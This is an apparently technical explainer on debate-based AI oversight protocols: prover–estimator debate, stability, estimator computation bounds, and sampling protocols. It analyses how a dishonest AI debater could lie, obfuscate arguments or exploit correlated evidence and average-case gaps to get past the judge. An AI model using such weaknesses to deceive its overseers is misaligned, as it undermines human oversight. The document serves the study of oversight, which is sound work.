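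The method needs a lot of evidence because each split triples the number of pieces. An argument with three splits needs 3³ = 27 independent pieces for each question that a person would originally have answered.

The calculation works only if the pieces of evidence fail independently. Under the 2025 definition of stability, Bob could not assume that they fail together, because his probability for the second piece had to be within 1% of the truth even after a draw had made the first one wrong.

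Under the July 2026 definition he can give each of the three pairs a 0.5% chance of failing together. Each piece belongs to two pairs, so it is wrong 1% of the time, as the definition allows. The majority fails 1.5% of the time. With ten subclaims the conclusion then fails 15% of the time, compared with 10% without voting. The July 2026 version leaves out the voting method, which could not have made arguments more stable under its new definition.

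Voting also created a safety problem. A lack of stability harms only an honest Alice. But the voting method replaces the original question with what most of the evidence supports, and the two questions have the same answer only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If 27 studies all used the same faulty dataset, the majority is wrong. Honest debaters would correctly report what the majority supports, and the judge would accept a false answer.

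Brown-Cohen and colleagues stated this limitation. Asking people more questions about individual pieces of evidence cannot establish that the pieces are independent, so someone has to know how the evidence came about. Brown-Cohen and Irving left open whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if their errors are linked. A commenter gave an example of linked errors. If people always find negatively worded claims improbable, Alice can word all her subclaims the same way, because she writes them. Irving called systematic bias a big issue.

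*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed forum post by a self-taught newcomer, calculates how much harm correlated errors can do. If each piece of evidence is wrong 1% of the time and they are always wrong together, the majority is wrong 1% of the time, however many pieces there are. Checking any single piece would not reveal the problem. Even weak correlation matters. By the standard formula, a million pieces whose errors have a correlation of 0.01 are worth less than 100 independent ones.

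Leaving out the voting method doesn't remove this risk, because the debaters still need to agree on a combining rule. The rule might require that most papers in a field be sound and support the claim. If those papers share a flaw that the people judging them miss, an honest debate will still reach the wrong conclusion.

### Evidence reviews, proofs and code

Reviews that combine the results of many studies suit the protocol well. Researchers often leave out each study in turn to see how much the overall result changes, and a review whose result changes little tends to have a low ρ. Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural, since people should distrust an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgement at every step and would fail if one judgement changed. They also connect it to the robust computations in Chen and colleagues' single-prover protocols. If changing any 1% of the oracle's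 answers leaves the output the same, ρ is at most about 100.

Proofs and code are a poor fit for the stability requirement. Splitting a program into 200 functions that must all work gives ρ = 200. Tests can make the argument for each function more stable, because if Alice offers many tests of different kinds, Bob's doubts about any one of them matter little. But the program still fails if any one function is broken.

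The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects most computations to include at least one unstable step. For example, a model may have to spell out what a vague question means before it presents evidence, and all the evidence is useless if it gets the meaning wrong. The institute also asks whether there is a better definition of stability than the one in the 2025 proofs.

One unstable step doesn't have to rule out an argument. The proof above still works if ρ differs between splits, provided that the stake grows by the ρ of the split just completed. Suppose an argument has 970,299 leaves, with one 99-way split in which everything must hold and two 99-way splits that are votes with two-thirds majorities. The factor ρ^d would then become 99 × 4 × 4 = 1,584. The published protocol uses a single ρ for all the splits, which would have to be 99 here, so ρ^d would equal the number of leaves and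 the protocol would save nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest treating exact and fuzzy claims differently. Exact claims, such as the steps of a mathematical proof, might go to a formal proof system like Lean, where it doesn't matter how fragile the argument is. Debate would handle the claims that need human judgement, which are also more likely to have several lines of evidence. Some problems involve both kinds of claim. A computer can prove that a program meets its specification, but it takes human judgement to decide whether the specification describes what the user wanted, and there may be only one line of evidence for that.

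### Barnes's objection

Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that the result should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a little misleading and expected it to change, but the July 2026 version has the same title.

Her objection is about the original problem. A judge can always avoid accepting obfuscated arguments by rejecting every argument that might be one, and Barnes and Christiano never claimed otherwise. The problem was that this also rejects long honest arguments, like the two from physics in their 2020 post. Barnes did not think that prover–estimator debate solved the examples in that post.

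Brown-Cohen and Irving had made the same division in their post, which describes stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. Irving replied to Barnes that he agreed with her comment. A protocol with a low ρ gives Alice almost nothing for a correct 99-step proof and nothing on average for an obfuscated argument. When an argument is unstable, the developers cannot train on that question, but the protocol does not accept or reward a false answer.

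Jacob Pfau, who worked with Irving on *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, was less sure. He suggested that many people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realised that the problem affected only completeness, and that they should change their views significantly. The safety case sketch depends on the answer because it relies on this protocol to rule out obfuscated arguments and lists stability as one of the protocol's requirements.

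Barnes saw two ways the problem might still be manageable. One was that a better protocol might recognise when the debaters would know where to look if an argument contained a flaw. They would know where to look in a proof of the primality test, because they understand the mathematics well enough to judge a proposed lemma quickly, but not in the search for a hidden factor. Such a protocol could trust long honest arguments that are unstable in the form people can check, which prover–estimator debate doesn't do.

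Alternatively, obfuscated arguments might rarely matter in practice. They may be hard to construct for an arbitrary claim, or debaters may usually be able to find a short and stable argument for what they know. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

Pfau proposed a task for measuring how often stable arguments exist. The debaters see a proof from a textbook, the judge does not, and the question is whether the textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. A dishonest debater can present a different correct proof, so checking the steps does not show which proof the textbook uses. The honest debater has to argue about which proof a textbook author would find natural. Pfau chose the task as a stand-in for research advice, such as which experiment to run next, and he did not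 know what independent evidence would look like for it.

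## How much computation the honest estimator needs

Prover–estimator debate is safe only if Bob's estimates keep Alice from gaining by lying. In the prime-number example, Bob needed only a remainder test and an even spread, because it was obvious what neither debater knew. In a debate about a pull request, it is much less clear which doubts are reasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every fixed Alice there is a Bob whose estimates keep her from gaining by lying. Their limit on his computation doesn't depend on how hard the subclaims are, but for arguments of any realistic size it is far more computation than writing out the whole argument would take.

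### Estimates that no test can tell from the truth

When a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, we see whether it rains but not the true probability, so we can only check whether the forecasts fit the weather over many days. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) makes this precise. A test takes a case, an outcome and possibly the forecast, and returns a number between −1 and 1. We average the test's results over all cases, once using the actual outcomes and once using outcomes drawn at random from the forecasts. If the two averages differ by less than δ for every test in an agreed set, the forecasts are indistinguishable from the truth at tolerance δ.

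In a debate, a case is a claim with its q subclaims, an outcome is a list of which subclaims are true, and the forecast is Bob's table of probabilities. The set of tests contains every short computation that consults Alice up to q times. Her payoff in a round depends on the direction she names and the subclaim she picks. Both come from consulting her, so the payoff is one of these tests. If she could gain from Bob's mistakes on average, her payoff would distinguish his table from the truth.

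The size Bob needs depends on how much access the tests have to him. According to *Outcome Indistinguishability*, a forecaster of moderate size is enough if each test has access to at most the forecast for the case being tested. If the tests can also query forecasts on other cases, the size in the paper's construction grows exponentially as the tolerance shrinks, and it grows faster still if they have access to the forecaster's code. Under the debate's rules, Alice sees only Bob's table for the current claim. The theorem does not cover an Alice who can question Bob about other claims or inspect his weights.

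### Correcting a guess until every test fails

Brown-Cohen and colleagues build Bob's table with a procedure they call Algorithm 1. Suppose every question is about a composite number like 4,331, and Alice claims each number is prime and splits its possible factors into four ranges. One range contains a factor, and neither debater can tell which.

1. Bob starts with a uniform table, which gives each of the 16 combinations of true and false subclaims a probability of 1/16.
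2. Look for a test whose averages on the true answers and on draws from Bob's table differ by at least δ.
3. If there is one, correct the table. When the truth scores higher on the test, raise the probability of each combination in proportion to its score, and when the truth scores lower, reduce it. Then replace the result with the nearest valid table, in which no entry is negative and the entries add up to 1.
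4. Repeat until no such test remains.

One test returns 1 if exactly one subclaim is false and 0 otherwise. It always returns 1 on the true answers. On Bob's uniform table it averages 4/16, because four of the 16 combinations have exactly one false subclaim. The gap is 3/4, so the procedure raises those four entries. If the step is 1/4, they rise to 5/16 and the whole table sums to 2. Subtracting 1/16 from every entry brings the total back to 1 and leaves the four entries at 1/4 and the other twelve at zero.

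This is the even spread Bob used in the prime-number debate. Another test might return 1 if the factor is in the range Alice would guess. The true answers and Bob's table both score 1/4 on average, unless Alice can find factors. No test remains, so the procedure stops after one correction.

If Alice can rule out the range from 2 to 17 by division, one more test can distinguish Bob's table from the true answers. It returns 1 if the factor lies in a range that Alice has ruled out, which never happens on the true answers but happens 1/4 of the time on Bob's table. A few more corrections move his probabilities towards zero for that range and 1/3 for each of the other three. Bob learns what Alice knows by consulting her, which is why the theorem can assume that she has no private knowledge.

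The procedure always stops after a limited number of corrections, because each one brings Bob's table closer to the truth. The distance from the truth is the squared difference between his probability and the true value (1 or 0), summed over all combinations and averaged over all questions. The uniform table starts at a distance of less than 1. If the gap on a test is at least δ, a correction with step s reduces the distance by at least 2sδ, minus an overshoot of at most s² × 2^q. Setting s = δ/2^q makes the net reduction at least δ²/2^q. Moving to the nearest valid table can't undo this, because the true answers are a valid table. Since the distance can't fall below zero, there are at most 2^q/δ² corrections.

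Brown-Cohen and colleagues reach the same result, up to a constant, from the standard guarantee for *online gradient descent*, a method that adjusts a guess each time a new measure of error arrives. In both versions the limit depends only on the number of combinations and the tolerance, so it is the same whether the subclaims are simple sums or the hidden factors of RSA-2048, and it does not grow with the number of tests.

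### A procedure that nobody can run

Every correction requires the average of a test on the true answers. In the example, computing that average means knowing which range contains the factor for every number in the distribution, and anyone who knew this would not need the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that their algorithm "cannot be run" because the truth "is available only with exponential compute".

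The proof uses the algorithm to show that a small Bob exists. Suppose someone with unlimited computing power runs the algorithm once and records which tests it used, in what order, and whether each correction went up or down. Bob is a circuit with this list built in. To estimate the subclaims of a new claim, he starts from the uniform table and repeats the listed corrections, calling Alice whenever a test requires it. He doesn't need to know the true answers, because the list already gives the direction of each correction. The theorem excludes the exponential work of making the list.

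In his exchange with Barnes about the protocol, Pfau asked whether she thought that refuting a dishonest argument was still inefficient in practice, and that the existence of small circuits for Bob was too weak a result to matter. Nobody settled his question in the thread. A real Bob would have to get his estimates from training, and the proof gives no method for that.

### From good estimates to small payoffs

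The soundness proof tracks Alice's payoffs through the debate. Her opening payoff depends on whether a draw from Bob's estimate matches her answer. Since she can't distinguish his estimates from the truth, the draw matches about as often as her answer is right. Her average opening payoff is therefore at most the share of questions she answers correctly, divided by ρ^(d+1), plus δ.

Alice could gain in two ways at each split. Bob's new table might make the combining rule come out true too often or too rarely compared with the true answers, or the probability he passed down for the claim might be wrong in a direction she can name. Exploiting either error would amount to a test that his tables have already passed, so each gains her at most δ on average. The argument about the probability he passed down works only for marginal probabilities, which is where the first version of the paper went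 wrong. The human judgement adds one more δ. At that stage, the copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate supplies the evidence, so she can't tailor it to the claim.

Together, the later stages are worth about 2d × δ to her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the total as (2d + 1) × δ and want it to be at most a small amount η, so they set δ = η/(2d + 1). Counting the opening and the human judgement separately gives 2d + 2 instead of 2d + 1, which doesn't affect the order of the bound.

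This gives the soundness half of Theorem 6.1. For every Alice there is a Bob against whom her average payoff is at most

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

and Bob's size is of order q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question in bits. The other half of the theorem is the guarantee of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) for an honest Alice with a stable argument and answerable subclaims. The factors in Bob's size come from different parts of the construction.

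| Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 2^q | The number of corrections is proportional to the number of combinations |
| 2^q | Each correction runs a test on every combination |
| 2^q | Bob has to state the whole table |
| q × n | One test applies the combining rule to q subclaims of n bits each, and may consult Alice q times |
| 1/η² | Halving the gain allowed to Alice quadruples the number of corrections |
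| d² | The payoffs from about d stages share the allowance η |

Bob needs a circuit of this size for each split, so a whole debate takes him about d times as much computation. The exponent was 2q in the June 2025 version and is 3q in the corrected theorem.

One entry in the table looks unnecessary. The circuit that replays the corrections computes all 2^q entries at every step, so by the end it has already computed the whole table that Bob must state. Based on Brown-Cohen and colleagues' lemma, 2^(2q) seems to be enough.

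The formula does not depend on how difficult the subclaims are. In the 2018 game, Alice could obfuscate her argument and force Bob to factor a 2,048-bit number. In this protocol, his work is a fixed multiple of hers, set by the shape of the argument and the precision required. This is what Brown-Cohen and colleagues mean by computation comparable to the opponent's.

### Why Alice has to commit first

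Theorem 6.2 uses these payoffs to describe how often Alice tells the truth in a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. This is a stable outcome of a game in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, anticipating that the other, the follower, will see it and respond as well as possible. Alice is the leader and Bob is the follower.

Suppose Alice answers a share γ of the questions wrong. Her best honest strategy earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, minus a small allowance for questions where she has no suitable argument. Against a Bob who responds well, her actual strategy earns at most (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) + η. If γ is large, she would earn more by being honest, so the outcome isn't an equilibrium.

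For this comparison to work, η must be small relative to the honest payoff. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set η = ε/ρ^(d+1) for a small ε, and allow each player to fall short of its best strategy by about η. The unsuitable questions then add up to 2ε to the error rate, Bob's imperfect estimates add ε, and the players' imperfect strategies add another 2ε. In every such equilibrium, Alice therefore answers less than a fraction 5ε of the questions wrongly, which is less than 5% when ε = 0.01.

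With ρ = 4 and three splits, the honest payoff is 1/256. The proof allows unsuitable questions, where Alice's argument is unstable or beyond her ability, to lower her average payoff by at most 2ε/256, or about 0.00008. But she can lose up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64, or about 1.33, on a question where she misjudges a subclaim, so in the worst case only about one question in 17,000 can be unsuitable.

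Alice can commit first without losing anything, because her honest strategy earns its guaranteed payoff against every Bob. Bob can't, because his list of corrections comes from tests that consult one particular Alice. The tests are also averaged over the claims that reach each round, which depend on how she splits claims and which subclaims she picks. A Bob built for an Alice who can't factor at all would spread the flaw evenly, and an Alice who had learned to rule out small factors could exploit this. Li and colleagues call Bob's guarantee technically much weaker than one in which his honest strategy works against everyone, since his winning strategy may depend on Alice's "in a potentially complicated way".

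The same limit appears in the mathematics behind the construction. A lemma from Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009) gives any function an efficient imitation that fools tests smaller than the imitation. Bob likewise has to be larger than the Alice he fools, and an Alice of his size might not be fooled. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) shows that the limit isn't absolute, by proving that every randomized yes-or-no function has an imitation of polynomial size that fools even polynomially larger tests.

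Their result is not enough to show that Bob could commit first, for two reasons. It covers a single yes-or-no outcome, while Bob has to imitate q answers at once. It also allows each test a constant advantage, but in debate the allowed advantage η shrinks by a factor of ρ with every extra split.

### An average over questions

The tests compare averages over all questions, so Bob's estimates can be badly wrong on a few of them. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.01, the tolerance δ is about 0.0000056. Suppose Alice can factor one number in a million and recognizes those numbers when she sees them. For a test that uses this ability, the average under the truth and the average under Bob's table differ by at most 0.000002, which is within the tolerance. The construction may therefore stop while Bob is completely wrong about those numbers, and Alice can profit by lying about them.

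This is enough for training as the theorem describes it, since a debater that maximizes its average payoff will be honest on almost every question. It is less useful for settling one important question after training, because that question could be among the exceptions, particularly if somebody chose it for that reason. Brown-Cohen and colleagues believed that an average-case analysis was necessary, though they listed making this precise as an open problem. Li and colleagues have since given a protocol that does not need one.

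### What the bound comes to

The calculations below apply the formula of Theorem 6.1 to particular arguments. The formula gives an upper bound on the computation Bob needs, so the actual amount may be far smaller.

Putting η = ε/ρ^(d+1) into the formula gives a size of order

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² × ρ^(2d+2)/ε².

The alternative is to write out the whole argument, as in doubly-efficient debate, which takes about q^d steps. Each extra level of splits multiplies the bound by about ρ² and the length of the written-out argument by q, so prover–estimator debate can need less computation only if ρ² is less than q. For a vote with a two-thirds majority, ρ = 4, so each split needs at least 17 subclaims. But at q = 17, the factor 2^(3q) in the bound is already 2^51, or about 2 × 10^15.

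The table uses ρ = 4 and ε = 0.01. It leaves out n, which would only make the bound larger, and the theorem's unspecified constant.

| Subclaims per split (q) | Splits (d) | Leaves in the written-out argument (q^d) | Bound on Bob's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 64 | 10^14 |
| 17 | 3 | 4,913 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 99 | 3 | 970,299 | 10^101 |
| 43 | 116 | 3 × 10^189 | 3 × 10^189 |

The row with 99 subclaims describes the survey of published papers, for which ρ = 4 looked favourable. But the bound allows Bob 10^101 steps to estimate the truth of 970,299 leaves, so it is no help there. The last row shows the smallest argument for which the bound is no larger than the number of leaves. No choice of q brings that size much below 10^189 leaves.

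A more robust argument helps, but not enough. Suppose every claim rests on a majority vote among seven true subclaims. Reversing the vote requires four of the seven to fail, so ρ = 7/4. The bound then drops below the number of leaves only after 42 splits, when the argument has about 3 × 10^35 leaves.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the estimator's computation as "a polynomial improvement" over checking the full argument. This claim concerns growth as the questions get longer and the arguments deeper. They hold q fixed, so 2^(3q) is a constant that the savings eventually outweigh. With q = 99 and ρ = 4, the factor ρ^(2d) grows roughly as the 0.6th power of the number of leaves. If the written-out argument becomes a million times longer, this part of the bound becomes only about 4,000 times larger. The claim is therefore compatible with the table, but the improvement begins at sizes that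 no argument will ever reach.

### How much lower the cost could be

The bound is certainly loose for some questions. In the prime-number example, with four subclaims and three splits, it allows about 500 billion corrections per table (16/δ²), but one was enough. The proof also requires Bob's table to pass every short test that consults Alice, although the argument about payoffs uses only a few of these tests per round.

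Results from cryptography bound the computation needed by a Bob who has to pass every test. Cryptographers study how large a program must be to fake a few leaked bits of information about a secret so that no efficient test can tell them from the real ones. If q bits leak, this is the same task as Bob's, which is to produce q plausible answers. *Simulating Auxiliary Inputs, Revisited* (2015) gives a program that is larger than the tests by a factor of about 2^(5q)/δ², and cites an earlier one with a factor of 2^(4q)/δ⁴. *On the Complexity of Simulating Auxiliary Input* (Chen, Chung and Liao, 2018) reduces the factor to roughly 2^q/δ² and proves that no construction can do much better if it treats the tests as black boxes and meets one further mild condition.

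Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, extended this lower limit to forecasters, ruling out a general method for building forecasters that are smaller than the tests they have to pass. The limit also applies to Bob's kind of estimate, because the tests he faces include all those that ignore his table. The 2018 program might need more computation in his case, though, because its tests aren't given the probabilities behind the fake bits, while Alice sees Bob's probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention an existing construction that handles this with computation proportional to 2^q. But its computation also grows with the size of Alice's model, and for a model with a trillion weights it would need less than their own method only above about 40 subclaims per split.

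Suppose Bob's computation could nevertheless be reduced to this limit, with 2^q in place of 2^(3q) and the other factors unchanged. At ρ = 4, the bound would then match the written-out argument at about 10^87 leaves instead of 10^189. The factor ρ^(2d+2) would remain because it comes from 1/δ², which is also part of the lower limit. The factor arises because an honest answer earns only 1/ρ^(d+1) while the last stage has a stake of 1, so Bob's estimates must be precise enough to keep Alice from gaining even that small amount at that stage.

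These limits apply to methods that must work for any question and any set of tests. Bob could still need little computation on questions where people can see how the uncertainty is distributed, as they can with a hidden factor. A reviewer who says that each of ten functions has an 80% chance of working, and that the bugs are probably unrelated, fills in 1,024 table entries with two judgements. Whether most real arguments allow such shortcuts is an empirical question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open whether Bob's size has a separate lower limit when ρ stays constant.

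## Sampling subclaims instead of estimating them

In prover–estimator debate, Bob's estimates take a lot of computation because Alice must not be able to tell them from the truth. Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, designed a protocol without estimates. Alice says which of her subclaims are true, and Bob picks one at random for her to defend. If a few wrong answers can't change the conclusion, Alice must answer many subclaims wrongly to reach a false conclusion, so Bob has a fair chance of picking one she answered wrongly.

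### The rules

The debaters and the judge again agree in advance on a combining rule, a number of splits d, and a limit ρ on how fragile an argument may be. Alice answers the question yes or no. Each of the d rounds that follow has four steps.

1. Alice splits the claim under debate into q subclaims and says whether each one is true or false.
2. The combining rule turns these q answers into an answer to the claim. If it differs from the answer Alice gave for the claim, she loses.
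3. Bob works out how fragile her answers are. If they are more fragile than ρ allows, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the rule and on her answers. That subclaim becomes the next claim under debate, and Alice is bound by the answer she gave to it.

After the last split, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

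In the social science example, Alice claims that 66 of 99 published papers are sound and support a statistical assumption. Bob picks one of the 66 at random, and Alice splits her claim about that paper into 99 further subclaims. Bob only has to see which of her answers the conclusion depends on, so he doesn't need to have read any of the papers.

An honest Alice always wins, whatever Bob does, if she can answer all her subclaims correctly and her arguments stay within ρ. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice also requires every split to be valid, meaning that the correct answers to the subclaims combine into the correct answer to the claim. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily recognize valid splits, and a debater who proposes an invalid one loses.

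### Fragility as a linear program

Step 3 measures fragility by *fractional block sensitivity*. A set of subclaims is a *sensitive block* if reversing Alice's answers to exactly those subclaims would reverse the verdict. For example, if the verdict is a majority vote over 99 subclaims and Alice answers yes to 66, any 17 of those 66 form a sensitive block, because reversing them would leave 49 yeses and a majority needs 50.

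Each sensitive block gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights of the blocks that contain any one subclaim may add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight these rules allow. Finding it is a *linear program*, a problem in which both the goal and the constraints are weighted sums. To solve this for the vote, we can arrange the 66 yeses in a circle and give a weight of 1/17 to every run of 17 neighbours. There are 66 such runs and each yes belongs to 17 of them, so the weights at each yes add up to exactly 1 and the total is 66/17, or about 3.88.

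The largest total weight equals the stability ρ of prover–estimator debate. Each block's weight, multiplied by a small number ε, can be treated as the probability that exactly the subclaims in that block are wrong. Each subclaim is then wrong with probability at most ε, as the definition of stability requires, and the conclusion is wrong with probability ε times the total weight. Every distribution of errors that the definition allows corresponds to a set of weights like this, so the largest total weight is also the largest factor by which a small probability of error in the subclaims can grow in the conclusion.

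Bob's picks come from a companion problem called the *dual*. He gives each subclaim a weight, making the overall total as small as possible while keeping the total in every sensitive block at least 1. For the vote, he puts 1/17 on each of the 66 yeses and nothing on the noes. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 yeses, so its weight is at least 1, and the overall total is again 66/17. The two problems have the same total for every combining rule, by a standard theorem about linear programs. Bob then picks each subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by the total, which in the vote means picking one of the 66 yeses with equal probability.

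### The chance of catching a lie

Suppose Alice's answer to the claim under debate is wrong, and let B be the set of subclaims she answered wrongly. Reversing her answers on B gives the correct answers, which combine into the correct verdict because the split is valid. Her original answers combine into the wrong verdict, or she would already have lost in step 2. So reversing her answers on B reverses the verdict, which makes B a sensitive block.

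Bob's weights on B therefore add up to at least 1, and step 3 ensures that his total is at most ρ, so he picks a subclaim in B with probability at least 1/ρ. When he does, the next claim under debate is also one that Alice has answered wrongly, and the same reasoning applies to it. After d splits, the person judges a claim she has answered wrongly, and rules against her, with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

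With ρ = 4 and three splits, Bob has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a lie in each debate. The chance that a lying Alice survives r debates is therefore at most (63/64)^r, which falls below 1% at r = 293. This bound holds even if Alice has unlimited computing power and changes her argument between debates.

In 293 debates, a person answers one question per debate and Alice answers at most 87,021 subclaims (297 per debate), while the full tree has 970,299 leaves. The saving grows with the length of the argument. At five splits, the tree has about 9.5 billion leaves, but 4,714 debates are enough, and Alice answers about 2.3 million subclaims.

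The table shows how this depends on what Alice claims at each of three splits. It uses the exact total of Bob's weights. For the 66 papers, that total is 3.88 instead of 4, so that row needs slightly fewer debates.

| Combining rule and Alice's answers | Bob's weight on each subclaim he may pick | Total weight | Chance of catching a lie in one debate | Debates for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
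| Majority, all 99 true | 1/50 | 1.98 | 1 in 7.8 | 34 |
| Majority, 66 of 99 true | 1/17 | 3.88 | 1 in 58.5 | 268 |
| Majority, 50 of 99 true | 1 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | 576,000 |
| All 99 must be true, and Alice says they are | 1 | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | 4.5 million |

Sampling doesn't reduce the number of questions in the last two rows. If Alice claims that exactly 50 papers support her, Bob can't do better than check all 50. Over three splits, she relies on 50³ = 125,000 leaves, and checking each once takes fewer questions than 576,000 random debates. For the rule that all 99 must hold, there are more debates than leaves in the entire tree. Setting ρ = 4 excludes both arguments, and Alice loses in step 3 of the first round.

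Obfuscated arguments fail in the same way. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime, splits the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. All ten claims must hold, so the fragility is 10. This exceeds the limit of ρ = 4, so Bob wins without knowing anything about the factors. If the designer had set ρ = 10 to admit such arguments, Bob's chance of catching her would be as small as in the 2018 game. But an honest Alice who defends a correct proof with ten necessary steps also exceeds the limit of 4, so Barnes's objection to prover–estimator debate applies here too.

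An honest Alice must also make very few mistakes. If she loses 1% of her debates because she mispredicts what a person will say, a rule that rejects her answer after a single loss in 293 debates would reject it about 95% of the time. A lying Alice may lose only 1.6% of her debates, and telling 1% from 1.6% reliably takes several thousand debates. The deterministic proof avoids this problem by assuming that Alice answers every subclaim correctly.

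### What Bob has to compute

Bob's linear program has one constraint for every sensitive block, and a set of q subclaims has up to 2^q − 1 blocks. That is up to 1,023 constraints for ten subclaims and about a million for twenty, which a computer can handle, but about 6 × 10^29 for 99 subclaims.

For simple rules, Bob doesn't need the full list. In a majority vote all the yeses count equally, so he gives them the same weight, which he finds with one division. If some papers count for more than others, finding the block that his weights cover least is a version of the knapsack problem, which here means finding the set of items with the smallest total weight whose values reach a given total. Computers solve such problems quickly when the votes are small whole numbers.

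Other rules may be much harder. If the rule can be any short program, then even checking whether some set of answers would reverse the verdict is the satisfiability problem, which has no known fast general method. Li and colleagues call Bob's strategy "efficiently computable" and assume that the combining rule is simple. They bound the computation of an honest Alice, but not the time Bob needs for his linear program. The protocol thus moves the dependence on 2^q into Bob's linear program, where a sensible choice of rule can avoid it. Everyone agrees on the rule before the debate, so somebody could check in advance that its weights are easy to find.

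A dishonest Bob might falsely object that Alice's answers are too fragile. The proof that an honest Alice always wins assumes step 3 is done correctly, so the judge needs a way to check the objection. Bob can support a true objection by listing sensitive blocks whose weights satisfy the constraints and add up to more than ρ. By another standard fact about linear programs, q blocks are always enough. The judge applies the combining rule once per block, at most 99 times in the example, and adds up the weights.

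### How it compares with prover–estimator debate

For the survey of 99 papers with three splits, the theorem about prover–estimator debate allows Bob around 10^101 steps. Under the sampling protocol, he needs 293 random draws for each split. The number of debates depends on ρ and d but not on q. Three more splits make the tree about a million times larger but multiply the number of debates by 4³ = 64, while the corresponding part of the estimator's bound grows by a factor of 4^6 = 4,096.

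Unlike the estimator, Bob does not have to fit his strategy to a particular Alice, so his method still works if he publishes it before he knows who his opponent is. Li and colleagues conclude that honesty is a *dominant strategy* for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the other debater does. They expect training to reach this kind of outcome more reliably than the Stackelberg equilibrium of prover–estimator debate, but they report no training experiments.

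For Bob, the claim holds only approximately. In a single debate, a Bob who can see which paper is flawed does better by choosing it than by drawing at random. Under the guarantee, random draws win almost surely once the debate is repeated often enough, so better knowledge can then improve his chances by at most 1%. An honest Alice is unaffected because she wins against every Bob.

The guarantee also holds for each question separately, whereas the estimator's guarantee holds on average over many questions. A lie about any question has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of being caught in each debate.

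Both protocols handle the same arguments, those with answerable subclaims and limited fragility. In prover–estimator debate, the limit on fragility affects only whether an honest Alice can win. When Bob samples, his chance of catching a dishonest Alice depends directly on the limit, so step 3 has to enforce it.

In both protocols, honesty earns Alice only slightly more than lying in a single debate. With ρ = 4 and three splits, a lying Alice can win up to 63 of 64 sampling debates, while an honest Alice wins all 64. In prover–estimator debate, she earns 1/256 by being honest and about nothing by lying. Both differences shrink in proportion to 1/ρ^d as arguments get deeper, so developers have to run more debates for a model to learn that honesty earns more.

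### Why sampling is close to the best possible

Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that can only ask people questions needs about as many questions as this one, so the dependence on ρ^d is not a weakness of this particular protocol.

In the three-level vote where 66 of 99 subclaims are true at every split, Alice's conclusion rests on 66³ = 287,496 leaves. Reversing it requires making 17 subclaims false at the top, 17 below each of those, and 17 below each of those again, for a total of 17³ = 4,913 false leaves. If these are chosen at random from the 287,496, each leaf is false with probability 4,913/287,496, or 1 in 58.5. A checker who asks about m leaves therefore finds a false one with probability at most m/58.5. Otherwise, the checker sees the same answers as in an honest argument.

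The general proof does the same for any combining rule. It uses the block weights from the linear program to choose which answers to reverse, so that any given leaf is unlikely to be among them. Suppose every split has fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ. Then for any checker that asks m questions, there is a second set of human answers that reverses the conclusion but changes the checker's chance of accepting by at most m/ρ^d. To be right with probability 1 − ε in both cases, the checker needs at least (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d questions. In the example, 99% reliability requires at least 58 questions, and sampling uses 268.

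The checker here is Bob, who is honest, together with the judge. Its m questions include those that Bob answers by predicting human judgement. In full-transcript debate, a person answers at most one question and Bob predicts the answers to all the others, so the protocol is consistent with the bound.

The result depends on three assumptions, and each one suggests a way around it.

People's judgement is a black box, so the only way to learn an answer is to ask for it. The remainder test shows how much this restriction matters, because it uses the rules of divisibility to replace a search through 64 possible factors with 17 multiplications. Li and colleagues think a similar shortcut for human judgement is implausible, since finding one would require someone to "read the code" behind that judgement. They think a milder departure from the black box might help.

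The bound assumes that the leaves are all different questions. If the 99 subclaims of a split all depend only on whether one dataset is reliable, one answer settles them all. Real evidence often partly overlaps, and a checker who knows how it overlaps may need fewer questions than the bound.

The tree of subclaims is also fixed and visible to everyone. The bound applies to checking one argument, and another argument for the same conclusion may be less fragile. An honest Alice therefore gains by looking for less fragile evidence, even if no protocol can reduce the computation needed to check her current argument.

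Li and colleagues also ask whether a protocol could use the limits on Alice's computation. Nobody has yet found rules that penalize her for not knowing where the flaw in her argument is without also penalizing an honest debater whose argument has many necessary steps.

### One prover and a robust computation

The single-prover protocols of Chen and colleagues need no second AI system if the computation is robust to changes in a fraction ε of the human answers.

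In the paper's most efficient protocol for this case, the prover runs the whole computation and records every question to people and the answers it relies on. It sends the verifier a *hash* of this record, which is a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly match to a different record. It then gives a short cryptographic proof that a record with this fingerprint leads to the claimed output. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and asks people those questions. If the output is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong, and the verifier misses all of them with probability at most about 14%. Checking more entries lowers this probability.

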